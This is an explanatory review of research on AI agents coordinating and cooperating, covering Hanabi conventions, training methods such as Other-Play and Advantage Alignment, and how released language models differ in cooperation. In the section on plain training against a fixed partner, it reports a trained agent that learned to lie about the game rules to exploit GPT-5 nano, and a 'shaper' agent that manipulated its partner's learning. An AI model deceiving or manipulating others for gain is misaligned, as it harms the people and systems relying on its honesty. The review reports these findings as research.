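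The twelve agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so differences in design may explain part of the fall. One agent from an earlier project averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, although Hu and colleagues had picked it for its high cross-play score. In later experiments, agents that differed only in seed scored very low in cross-play.

The twelve runs converged almost perfectly in their self-play scores, but the conventions behind those scores were contingent. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes likewise use different anatomy to reach the same grubs, but they don't have to work together. For agents that do, using different means to the same end can be as damaging as not cooperating at all.

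### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, targets conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. They explain it with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, but agents from different runs match only a ninth of the time, for an average score of 0.11. They would do better to pull the tenth lever, which stands out because it is the only one worth 0.9.

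A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and E is the average over all such draws. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers. A policy of pulling a particular one of them is then worth only 0.11 during training, while the tenth lever is still worth 0.9, so Other-Play agents learn to pull the tenth.

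In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. The training program shuffles the colours separately for each agent, so one agent's red may be the other's green. A convention such as "red means play your second card" then fails during training, and the agents don't learn it. Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with and without an additional task, in which agents learn to predict whether each of their cards is playable:

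| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The human players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the other. (In these games, teams that lost all their lives kept their points.)

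Other-Play requires the developer to know the game's symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries*, a 2025 paper, relaxes this requirement by learning from play which relabellings leave the expected score unchanged. But some conventions don't depend on a symmetry. Colours and ranks are not interchangeable, because ranks have an order and colours don't, so shuffling colours cannot rule out a convention based on rank hints or one based on colour hints. Of the twelve agents trained with SAD and Other-Play, one learned to use colour hints where most of the others used rank hints, and it was the worst partner for the rest.

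### Off-belief learning

In self-play, the best response to a hint depends on when the partner gives such hints, and the best time to give a hint depends on how the partner responds. Many combinations are stable, and chance determines which one a run reaches. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break this circle by making an agent interpret the past and the future differently. The agent interprets all earlier moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but expects all later moves to come from π₁, the policy it is learning. It chooses action *a* with probability

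π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τ)/T)

where τ is everything the player has seen and done so far, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q is the expected total reward from an action, given what π₀ implies about the hidden cards. The temperature T sets how often the agent chooses actions that look worse.

If π₀ moves at random, a hint of "red" reveals only that the cards are red. In a small game that illustrates this effect, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gets 0.5 points.

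Self-play agents learn to signal with the light and score 10 with their own partners. But some runs use "on" for cat and others for dog, so pairs from different runs score 10 about half of the time and −10 otherwise. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then average 0, so he declines, and Alice can expect only 0.5 from using the light. She can expect 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall, which costs 5 points but lets the pair score 10. In ten runs, the agents learned to remove the wall, and they scored 5 with partners from any run.

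Developers can repeat the procedure with the learned policy as the new π₀. At level 2, an agent assumes that its partner gives useful hints, as a level 1 agent would, so conventions return in a controlled way. Hu and colleagues trained five agents per method and also paired them with three other partners. One used the rank convention, another used the colour convention, and the third imitated human play from about 240,000 online games:

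| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank partner | Colour partner | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agents show that a team can score almost 21 points without any conventions. Other-Play scores low with the colour partner because of the same failure as in the worked example, here over a whole game.

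### Why there is only one policy, and when

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has a single solution by working backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, an action's value depends only on its immediate reward and on beliefs about the hidden cards. Those beliefs come from π₀, so they are the same in every run, and the formula gives one set of action probabilities. At the move before, the values also depend on π₁ at the last move, which is already fixed. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move. The proof would fail for self-play, where beliefs at the last move depend on how the partner has learned to play earlier moves.

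The proof has several assumptions:

- All developers use the same π₀ and the same temperature.
- The temperature is above zero, so equally good actions get equal probabilities. If agents always took the best action, different runs could break ties differently.
- The game has a maximum length.
- Only one player acts at a time.
- The agents compute the values exactly, which neural networks do not.

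Any π₀ that ignores a player's private information leads to the same beliefs at level 1, so the choice of π₀ matters less than inexact values do. In the game with the pet, runs began to diverge at higher levels because some situations were rare and the errors grew from one level to the next.

If players move simultaneously, developers can treat their moves as a sequence in which the second player doesn't see the first move, but they then have to agree on the order. This makes the policy unique again, though it may be a bad policy. In the lever game, the second player assumes that the first chose at random, so each of the nine levers has an expected value of 0.1 and the tenth has 0.09. At a very low temperature, both players choose at random among the nine and score 0.11 on average. *Expected Return Symmetries* also reports that off-belief learning fails in this game.

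### One setting closes most of the gap

By 2025, ordinary self-play could match these specialised methods. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used a standard policy-gradient method that rewards agents for keeping their choices varied. The size of this reward, the entropy coefficient, is a routine setting. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. The average scores were:

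| Players | Self-play, low coefficient | Cross-play, low coefficient | Self-play, high coefficient | Cross-play, high coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low coefficient was 0.01 and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 for five players. Within each group, agents differed only in their seed. A developer who looked only at self-play scores would have had a slight reason to prefer the low coefficient, even though it makes agents in larger teams nearly useless to partners from other training runs.

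Each average comes from only four or five seeds. If each run chose between two conventions by coin toss, four runs would all agree one time in eight. But Forkel and colleagues also found that two-player agents with somewhat different high coefficients were almost perfectly compatible, so the agreement is probably not due to luck.

A convention works only if both players follow it reliably, and a large reward for variety makes them too unpredictable to do so. Forkel and colleagues prove that when the coefficient on this reward is high enough, learning leads to the same policy from every starting point. The proof covers policies that are stored in tables and trained with the exact gradient. An earlier version also covered the noisy steps of real training, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

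The same unpredictability can prevent useful cooperation. In a version of the pet game where removing the wall deducts 8 points, doing so is still worth 2 points, while ending the game is worth 1. Agents with a high enough coefficient ended the game anyway, because Alice could not rely on Bob to name the pet he saw. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that agents hardly learned to play.

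Agents from different developers would differ in more than their seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, imitated this by varying details such as the network design and learning-rate schedule of an Other-Play program for Yokai. They kept the 11 versions that played well enough and trained eight seeds of each. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that cross-play between seeds is a fair substitute for cross-play between implementations, at least for this method in this game.

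All these developers would still have to choose the same learning method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a 2025 benchmark, does not make that assumption and tests Hanabi agents with imitations of human players. This is a harder test. In Hu and colleagues' table, the level 4 agents scored 23.76 with each other but only 14.46 with the rank partner, which had trained with a different method, Other-Play.

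### Language models as partners

Language models can play Hanabi from a written description, without training on the game. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them, and the best averaged about 15 points. Teams that mixed two models scored between the two models' self-play scores and did not collapse as the SAD agents did. However, 15 points is well below the 21 that off-belief agents reached without conventions, even though Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. The models may be compatible partly because they have few elaborate conventions that could conflict.

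Clashes do occur in simpler games. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had five models write programs for the pet game and told them to aim for high scores with independently written partners. Removing the wall would have guaranteed 5 points. The average scores were:

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
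|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were consistent with themselves but not with other models, while the other three often contradicted themselves. The middle column is based on only three pairs per model and doesn't compare training runs.

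When the models chose each move themselves instead of writing a program, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned in one game that turning the light on should mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 called the opposite convention natural. More recent models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 5's rate rose from zero to 74 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

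Shared habits from text can also help agents coordinate. In another game with two equally good conventions, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because most of them matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. An agent that ignored labels would have had to accept a safe score of 8. But in a version where the best policy reversed that order, the average was 6.48. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the order is reversed for the German words *Katze* and *Hund*.

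Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short set of principles that developers could agree to put in every agent's prompt, instructing it to avoid any convention that it could swap for an equivalent one. With these principles, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in the pet game, over five games each. The principles did not improve scores in a small version of Hanabi, where many failures came from one player assuming that every hinted card was meant to be played.

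The principles also made agents too cautious in a ten-round game similar to the pet game. Ten rounds give partners time to establish a convention, and without the principles, pairs of the same model averaged 83 to 96 points out of 100. With them, the agents took the safe option in every round and scored 50. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, because an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random cannot learn a convention from them.

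## Language models trained by reinforcement in social dilemmas

Most of the agents discussed so far began training with random weights or an arbitrary table, so they had no social habits at the start. Language models do, because they have learned from human writing about fairness and reciprocity and their developers have trained them further to be helpful. Several of them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without any training on the game, although *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that released models differ in how they cooperate. In experiments by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), described in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, models lost these cooperative habits when reinforcement learning rewarded each agent for its own payoff.

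### Three games

The first game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game is probably in the language models' training data, so the prompt doesn't name it and calls the two moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. In every round, one kind of item is worth 10 apiece to the first player and 1 to the second, another kind is worth the reverse, and the third is worth the same to both. Both players know all the values. Each proposes how many of each kind to take, and if their proposals for a kind add up to more than ten, they split it in proportion to what they proposed. Their combined score is highest if each leaves the other the items that the other values more, but a player always gets more in that round by asking for everything.

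Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message, which may be true or false, and then proposes how to divide the coins. The players see both hands and both proposals before the next round.

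Suppose both players are honest about their hands. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the winner gets 100 and the loser 0, for an average of 50. If both ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 and 5, for an average of 27.5. The loser's greed therefore gains 5 and costs the partner 50. The table gives the average payoffs per round for each game, together with the threshold from Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, above which Q-learners should spend most of their time cooperating:

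| Game | T, R, P, S | γ for cooperation to dominate | γ in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | never | 0.9 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7, 127.5, 82.5, 68.3 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| Trust-and-Split, honest defector | 52.5, 50, 27.5, 25 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Trust-and-Split, lying defector | 55, 50, 27.5, 0 | never | 0.96 |

The formula is for much simpler learners, so it is only a rough guide here. It suggests that the payoffs alone could explain defection in the first game but not in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, it depends on whether defectors lie, because a partner who believes a lie gives up all the coins.

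### Credit from parallel games

Piche and colleagues trained the models with multi-agent GRPO, an adaptation of a common way to train language models (group relative policy optimisation). A model plays several games that share a random seed for the environment, so the hands and item values are the same in all of them. Any difference in reward must then come from what the agents did. In a group of K games, the credit for what an agent did in round *t* of game *k* is its advantage,

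A(t, k) = G(t, k) − average of G(t, m) over the other K − 1 games

where G is the agent's discounted reward from round *t* to the end. If an agent collects 12 from round 3 onwards and the other three games in its group yield 8, 10 and 6, its advantage is 12 − 8 = 4. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in that round more likely. The comparison replaces a separate network for estimating values, which is often unstable when researchers train language models.

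The same model plays both sides, as "Alice" and "Bob", with a different prompt for each role. But sharing weights does not give the players a shared interest. The credit for Alice's proposal depends only on Alice's reward, and the update does not account for Bob also learning.

Training left the original weights frozen and changed only an adapter, a small set of additional weights roughly 0.1 per cent of the model's size. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but Piche and colleagues set this penalty to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and close to zero in the other games. Little in the training therefore kept the models close to their original behaviour.

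### Greed from different starting points

The experiments used four models that are small by current standards: two Qwen models from Alibaba (7 and 8 billion parameters), a Llama model from Meta (8 billion) and a Gemma model from Google (4 billion). In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first scored more than 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection, and then drifted down to that level.

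In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. All of them ended at the greedy payoffs (82.5 and 27.5 in the table). In Split No-Comm, they asked for as much as possible of every item. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all the coins.

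Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same result in a prisoner's dilemma with a different set-up. They trained two separate copies of Gemma-2-2b, an older and smaller model, with another policy-gradient method. Each game had 20 rounds, and each copy saw only the previous round. In all five seeds, both copies ended up earning 1.00 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection.

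Their other games show that plain training, in which each agent pursues its own reward and ignores its partner's learning, doesn't always lead to the same outcome. In Chicken, a player who goes straight beats one who swerves, but if both go straight, they crash. In all ten runs, one agent learned to go straight and the other to swerve. Which one went straight depended on the random seed, so the same starting model and training can produce either the winner or the loser of a conflict. In a stag hunt, nine of ten runs ended with both players hunting hare, the worse of the two equilibria, and one ended with both hunting stag.

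### Do the models count as different ancestors?

The result of Piche and colleagues looks like a historical difference experiment in which the environment outweighs ancestry. Different starting models underwent the same selection and ended up with the same behaviour. Similarly, Travisano's bacterial clones converged despite very different initial fitness on maltose.

The four starting models are less different than their names suggest, since they share much of their training text and their developers taught them to follow instructions in similar ways. But in the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated some of the time at first and lost that habit in training, so a shared starting habit cannot explain how they ended up behaving. They may instead share a tendency to lose cooperation easily. A model with an unusual history, such as one trained for a long time to retaliate against cheats, might respond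 differently.

Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how often a single language model cooperated before training. The probability that a language model picks a move depends partly on the letter that stands for it, so they chose letters that made the agent cooperate about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. They then trained it with a partner designed to exploit it. The agent ended with between 0.01 and 0.07 points per round in all three cases, so its initial cooperation rate hardly affected its final score.

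Piche and colleagues later trained adapters of the same size to play strategies close to tit for tat, so small adapters have enough capacity for reciprocity, and their size is not a convincing explanation for the greed. Using small adapters does limit what we can conclude from the result about the whole model, because the original weights are still there and the developer can remove the adapter.

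The games last only ten rounds. If players know when a game ends, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with a fixed and a random number of rounds, which suggests that this reasoning did not cause the defection. Longer games might not help either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that greater recall of past rounds erodes cooperative intent in language models. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that training after the initial training on text amplifies this effect.

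Separating the effect of a model's history from chance would require training each model with many seeds. One run of the prisoner's dilemma takes about six hours on a high-end graphics processor, and one run of Trust-and-Split takes about 48 hours. Ruling out a 5 per cent exception rate requires 59 runs, which would take a single processor about 15 days for the prisoner's dilemma and almost four months for Trust-and-Split.

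However, all the models were trained by self-play with the same training rule. The experiment is therefore evidence that these models converge on greed under plain self-play, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of training. Weis and colleagues got small networks to cooperate by training them with a mix of partners.

### An update that includes the partner's gains

Piche and colleagues next changed the learning rule. LOLA, which anticipates the partner's next update, is impractical for language models because its cost grows with the square of the number of weights. They used Advantage Alignment instead, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed with small networks. It replaces the ordinary credit for player 1's action in round *t* with

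C₁(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · S₁(t), where S₁(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

and the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The first term, A₁(t), is the advantage used in plain training. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the same round, so it is positive if the partner did better than usual. S₁(t) adds up player 1's own past advantages, with less weight on older rounds, and is positive if the game has gone well for player 1 so far. The number β sets the strength of the added term. If it is 0, the rule is ordinary multi-agent GRPO.

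An invented example with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 shows how this encourages reciprocity. In the third round, cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and defecting has the opposite effects. If the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were 2 and 1, S₁ is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52. If they were −2 and −1, it is −2.52. The credits are:

| Rule and history | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
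|---|---|---|
| Plain training, either history | −1 | 1 |
| Advantage Alignment, good history | 3.54 | −3.54 |
| Advantage Alignment, bad history | −5.54 | 5.54 |

Plain training discourages cooperation regardless of how earlier rounds went. Training with the added term encourages the agent to help a partner after good rounds and harm it after bad ones.

Duque and colleagues derive the term from the assumption that a partner is more likely to choose actions that bring it a higher expected reward, rather than adding it as an arbitrary bonus for reciprocity. When the partner does something that helps the agent, the agent benefits if that action becomes more common. The agent can make the action more valuable to the partner by treating the partner well in later rounds. The product of the agent's past advantages and the partner's current one captures this incentive.

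Duque and colleagues also prove that the term Advantage Alignment adds vanishes at an equilibrium. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and agents that already always defect have no incentive to change. A language model's cooperative habits could help, because training would then start some distance from that equilibrium. These habits are not essential, though, since small networks without them also learned something close to tit for tat, on average over ten seeds.

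The rule requires a measure of the partner's reward. In self-play, the training program has both players' rewards, but a company training its agent against another company's would usually have to estimate the other side's payoffs.

### How the agents treat different partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen agents with Advantage Alignment, using eight seeds per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperates. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected, as tit for tat does. In Split No-Comm, a single defection could lead to lasting retaliation, which is closer to grim trigger.

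Trust-and-Split requires partners that can talk, so the researchers trained both defectors and cooperators. Plain training produced the defectors. To produce the cooperators, they rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. These cooperators got the highest possible reward with each other, but the defectors easily exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with the cooperators and with each other, and almost always defected against the defectors. This would make them conditional cooperators, and conditional cooperation is closer to a disposition than anything the pricing algorithms learned.

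About six of eight seeds succeeded in each game. One run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, and two runs in each of the other games ended at the level of persistent defection. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the probabilities computed during text generation and during training, after which the models increasingly failed to follow the required format. The cause may therefore be the software rather than the game. Two failures in eight are compatible with a true failure rate from 3 to 65 per cent.

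In Split No-Comm, the agents averaged about 86 per cent of the full cooperative payoff, but six agents at 93 per cent and two greedy ones at 65 per cent would give the same average.

The researchers also chose β to get cooperation. They tried 0.5, 1 and 2, and kept the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which differed in each game. Agents are more likely to end up greedy if β is too small, and if it is too large they can raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Cooperation is repeatable across most seeds, but only after a search over settings.

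In Advantage Alignment, agents play half of their games against earlier versions of themselves, which might have explained the cooperation. To check this, Piche and colleagues kept the earlier versions as opponents but set β to 0. Agents trained with three random seeds failed to learn cooperative strategies, so playing against earlier versions was not enough to produce cooperation.

Duque and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed the alternatives in Commons Harvest. Their agents scored 1.63 and the best alternative scored 0.94, on a scale where an agent that moves at random scores 0 and a reference exploiter scores 1. But the team followed a contest's rules and tested only the best of ten seeds, so the 1.63 shows what the method can achieve rather than how a typical run performs.

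### Plain training against a fixed partner

The ordinary training rule can also lead to cooperation. Piche and colleagues used it to train a new agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent learned to cooperate, because cooperation is the best reply to a partner that reciprocates both cooperation and defection.

The same rule produced exploitation when partners did not retaliate. The researchers trained a Qwen agent in Trust-and-Split against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 150 updates, the agent was ahead of GPT-5 nano, and the gap kept growing. The agent sometimes misrepresented the rules of the game, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and asked for most of the coins, which GPT-5 nano accepted. This experiment used one seed, but another agent learned the same deception against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model.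 In the example that Piche and colleagues examined, the larger model reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying.

The comparison suggests why self-play destroys cooperative habits. A cooperative model that does not retaliate against greedy play rewards its partner for playing more greedily, and in self-play the partner is the same model. The agents' honesty also depended on their partners. Lying gains nothing when both players claim all the coins anyway, so self-play did not reward deception.

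An agent that anticipates its partner's learning can also exploit that partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper" that sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after its partner has updated several times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got 3.96 points per round and its partner got 0.10, less than the partner would have got from mutual defection. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped. In the stag hunt, where exploiting its partner gains it nothing, the shaper led its partner to the better equilibrium in every run.

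### Other ways to change the reward

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, against scripted partners. They first had the models imitate expert strategies, then trained them with a reward that subtracted penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming the joint outcome.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra payoff that hostile partners could gain over Qwen fell from 5.0 to 1.25, and Qwen's own payoff against the training partners rose from 1.64 to 2.38. The same training left Gemma, which was already much harder to exploit, about where it began. For Qwen, the shortfall from the best joint outcome rose from 0.15 to 0.26, so Qwen did not simply become more cooperative. The study has no version trained on payoff alone, so it cannot show what the penalties contributed.

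Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, avoided the conflict of interest by having one program control all ten agents in Clean Up. A language model with fixed weights wrote the program, then revised it three times after seeing the agents' average reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents' total reward per time step rose from 0.45 to 1.79, and to 2.75 when the model also saw measures such as equality. The model was asked to maximise reward per agent, but all ten agents would have copied any selfish strategy in the program, so the model had no one to exploit.

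### Whether greed spreads to other tasks

A language model uses the same weights to play a game and to summarise a document, so training it to claim every coin in the game can affect its summaries, though it may not. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites evidence that fine-tuning on narrow tasks can produce misalignment across unrelated domains. It is therefore plausible that greed learned in a game would spread to other tasks, but a game that openly rewards greed may change behaviour less broadly than other harmful training data.

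According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues rewarded a language model for following moral principles in one set of games and found that it also followed them in other games. *MoralReason* cautions that the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training games, so it is hard to establish that the model learned anything general.

A self-interested model may also appear fair in another game. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a model fine-tuned on examples of purely self-interested choices still offered equal splits in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A selfish player who expects unequal offers to be rejected has good reason to propose an equal split, so these offers do not show that the model preferred fairness.

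A better test would measure the model outside the games, before and after training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) tracks 12 traits with standard questions in more than 3,500 games. It studies exposure to malicious partners during play, but its questions would also suit this test. Researchers could put these questions to a model before training, after plain training and after Advantage Alignment, with several seeds for each. If the plainly trained models changed and the Advantage Alignment models did not, the cause would be what the models had learned about treating a partner, since both groups would have played the same game.

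## Released language models from different developers

A developer trains a large commercial language model at great expense and releases one version, and nobody repeats the training just to see whether the model turns out cooperative again. Researchers can instead compare released models, much as biologists compare living species because they can't replay evolution. This comparison can show that models from different developers differ, but not whether the same training would produce the same difference again.

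A comparison of released models also has to account for shared descent, as did the study of monogamy in insects, which counted independent lineages instead of species. Several models from one developer are more like sister species than independent observations.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Felipe Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including social dilemmas, auctions, bargaining games and guessing games. The prompts labelled the moves with neutral letters, gave the history of play and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. Sixteen mostly small models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Nine larger models, which cost far more to run, played only the fixed strategies, facing each one once per game.

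The models were fairly similar in competence. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their strategic depth scores, which reflect how many steps of other players' reasoning a model anticipates, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

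| Developer | Models that also played each other | Models that played only fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39–40% (2 models) | 69–72% (4 models) |
| OpenAI | 2–50% (5 models) | 23–54% (3 models) |
| Google | 8–57% (4 models) | 36–56% (2 models) |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba | 20–49% (5 models) | – |

Affonso concludes that models learn competence from the training text they share, while each developer's later training determines how much they cooperate. Anthropic's larger models stand out for their cooperation, but three small models from other developers cooperated more than Anthropic's smaller ones.

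The paper sometimes labels these figures as rates in the prisoner's dilemma, but they are averages over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public-goods games, a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally and a bar that may get too crowded. A high cooperation rate also doesn't always produce the best joint result. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation, but their cooperation rate would be only 50 per cent.

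### The size of the gap

Affonso describes the range of cooperation rates, from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, as a 48-fold difference. Defection rates ran from 28.5 to 98.5 per cent, a 3.5-fold difference, so the ratio depends on which move one counts.

The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, has the same weakness. Affonso reports 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For the 25 cooperation rates it is about 0.52, but counting defections instead lowers it to 0.34. The problem also affects the paper's warning that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent between those two models, so defection less than doubled, from about 50 to 94 per cent.

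Coordination scores also have less room to differ. They measure how often two players choose the same option, which happens half the time when both choose at random between two options. One of the six coordination games is matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so even two perfect players match in only half of the rounds. Cooperation still varied more, by 70 percentage points compared with 23 for coordination and 36 for strategic depth, but these gaps are much smaller than a 48-fold difference suggests.

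### Changes between generations

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models. The Mini models went from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and 6.3 (GPT-5), and the even smaller Nano models from 15.1 (GPT-4.1) to 1.5 (GPT-5). In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose with each generation, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3.

Neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7 per cent. The lowest scores all come from small models, so they are weak evidence about a developer's models in general. Affonso suggests that cooperation increases with size within a generation, which fits GPT-5.4 better than GPT-5.3.

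Cooperation scores can change by 20 points or more between neighbouring versions of a model, so a model's score is a poor guide to how much its successors cooperate. This applies to the newer models that developers have since released, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The final round

Affonso's prompts stated the length of the game, so a purely selfish player would defect in the last round. The models handled the ending very differently. The table shows the percentage that cooperated in three of the ten rounds, averaged over the cooperation games:

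| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Some Claude models cooperate through the last round, the Gemini 3 models cooperate until the last round and then defect, and GPT-5 Nano defects throughout. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. The patterns don't correspond exactly to developers, since GPT-4.1 behaves like the Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between two patterns.

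Affonso suggests that the first group may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that these models mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But a tit-for-tat program, which has no values and ignores when the game ends, also cooperates in round ten if its partner cooperated in round nine. Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like such a program, cooperating 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. Affonso grants that these models may not apply the reasoning about the last round. Asking a model which final move earns the most would help test this, because a model that answers correctly and still cooperates knows that defecting would earn more.

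Affonso's label "grudge-holder" for the Gemini 3 models has a similar problem. These models cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time after a partner's defection, compared with 4 to 9 per cent for most Claude models. But tit for tat never cooperates immediately after a defection, and it resumes cooperating once its partner does. Evidence of a grudge would have to come from how a model behaves after its partner has returned to cooperating. Affonso also classes GPT-4.1 as an ordinary reciprocator, although its rate of 1.5 per cent is below the 3 per cent threshold.

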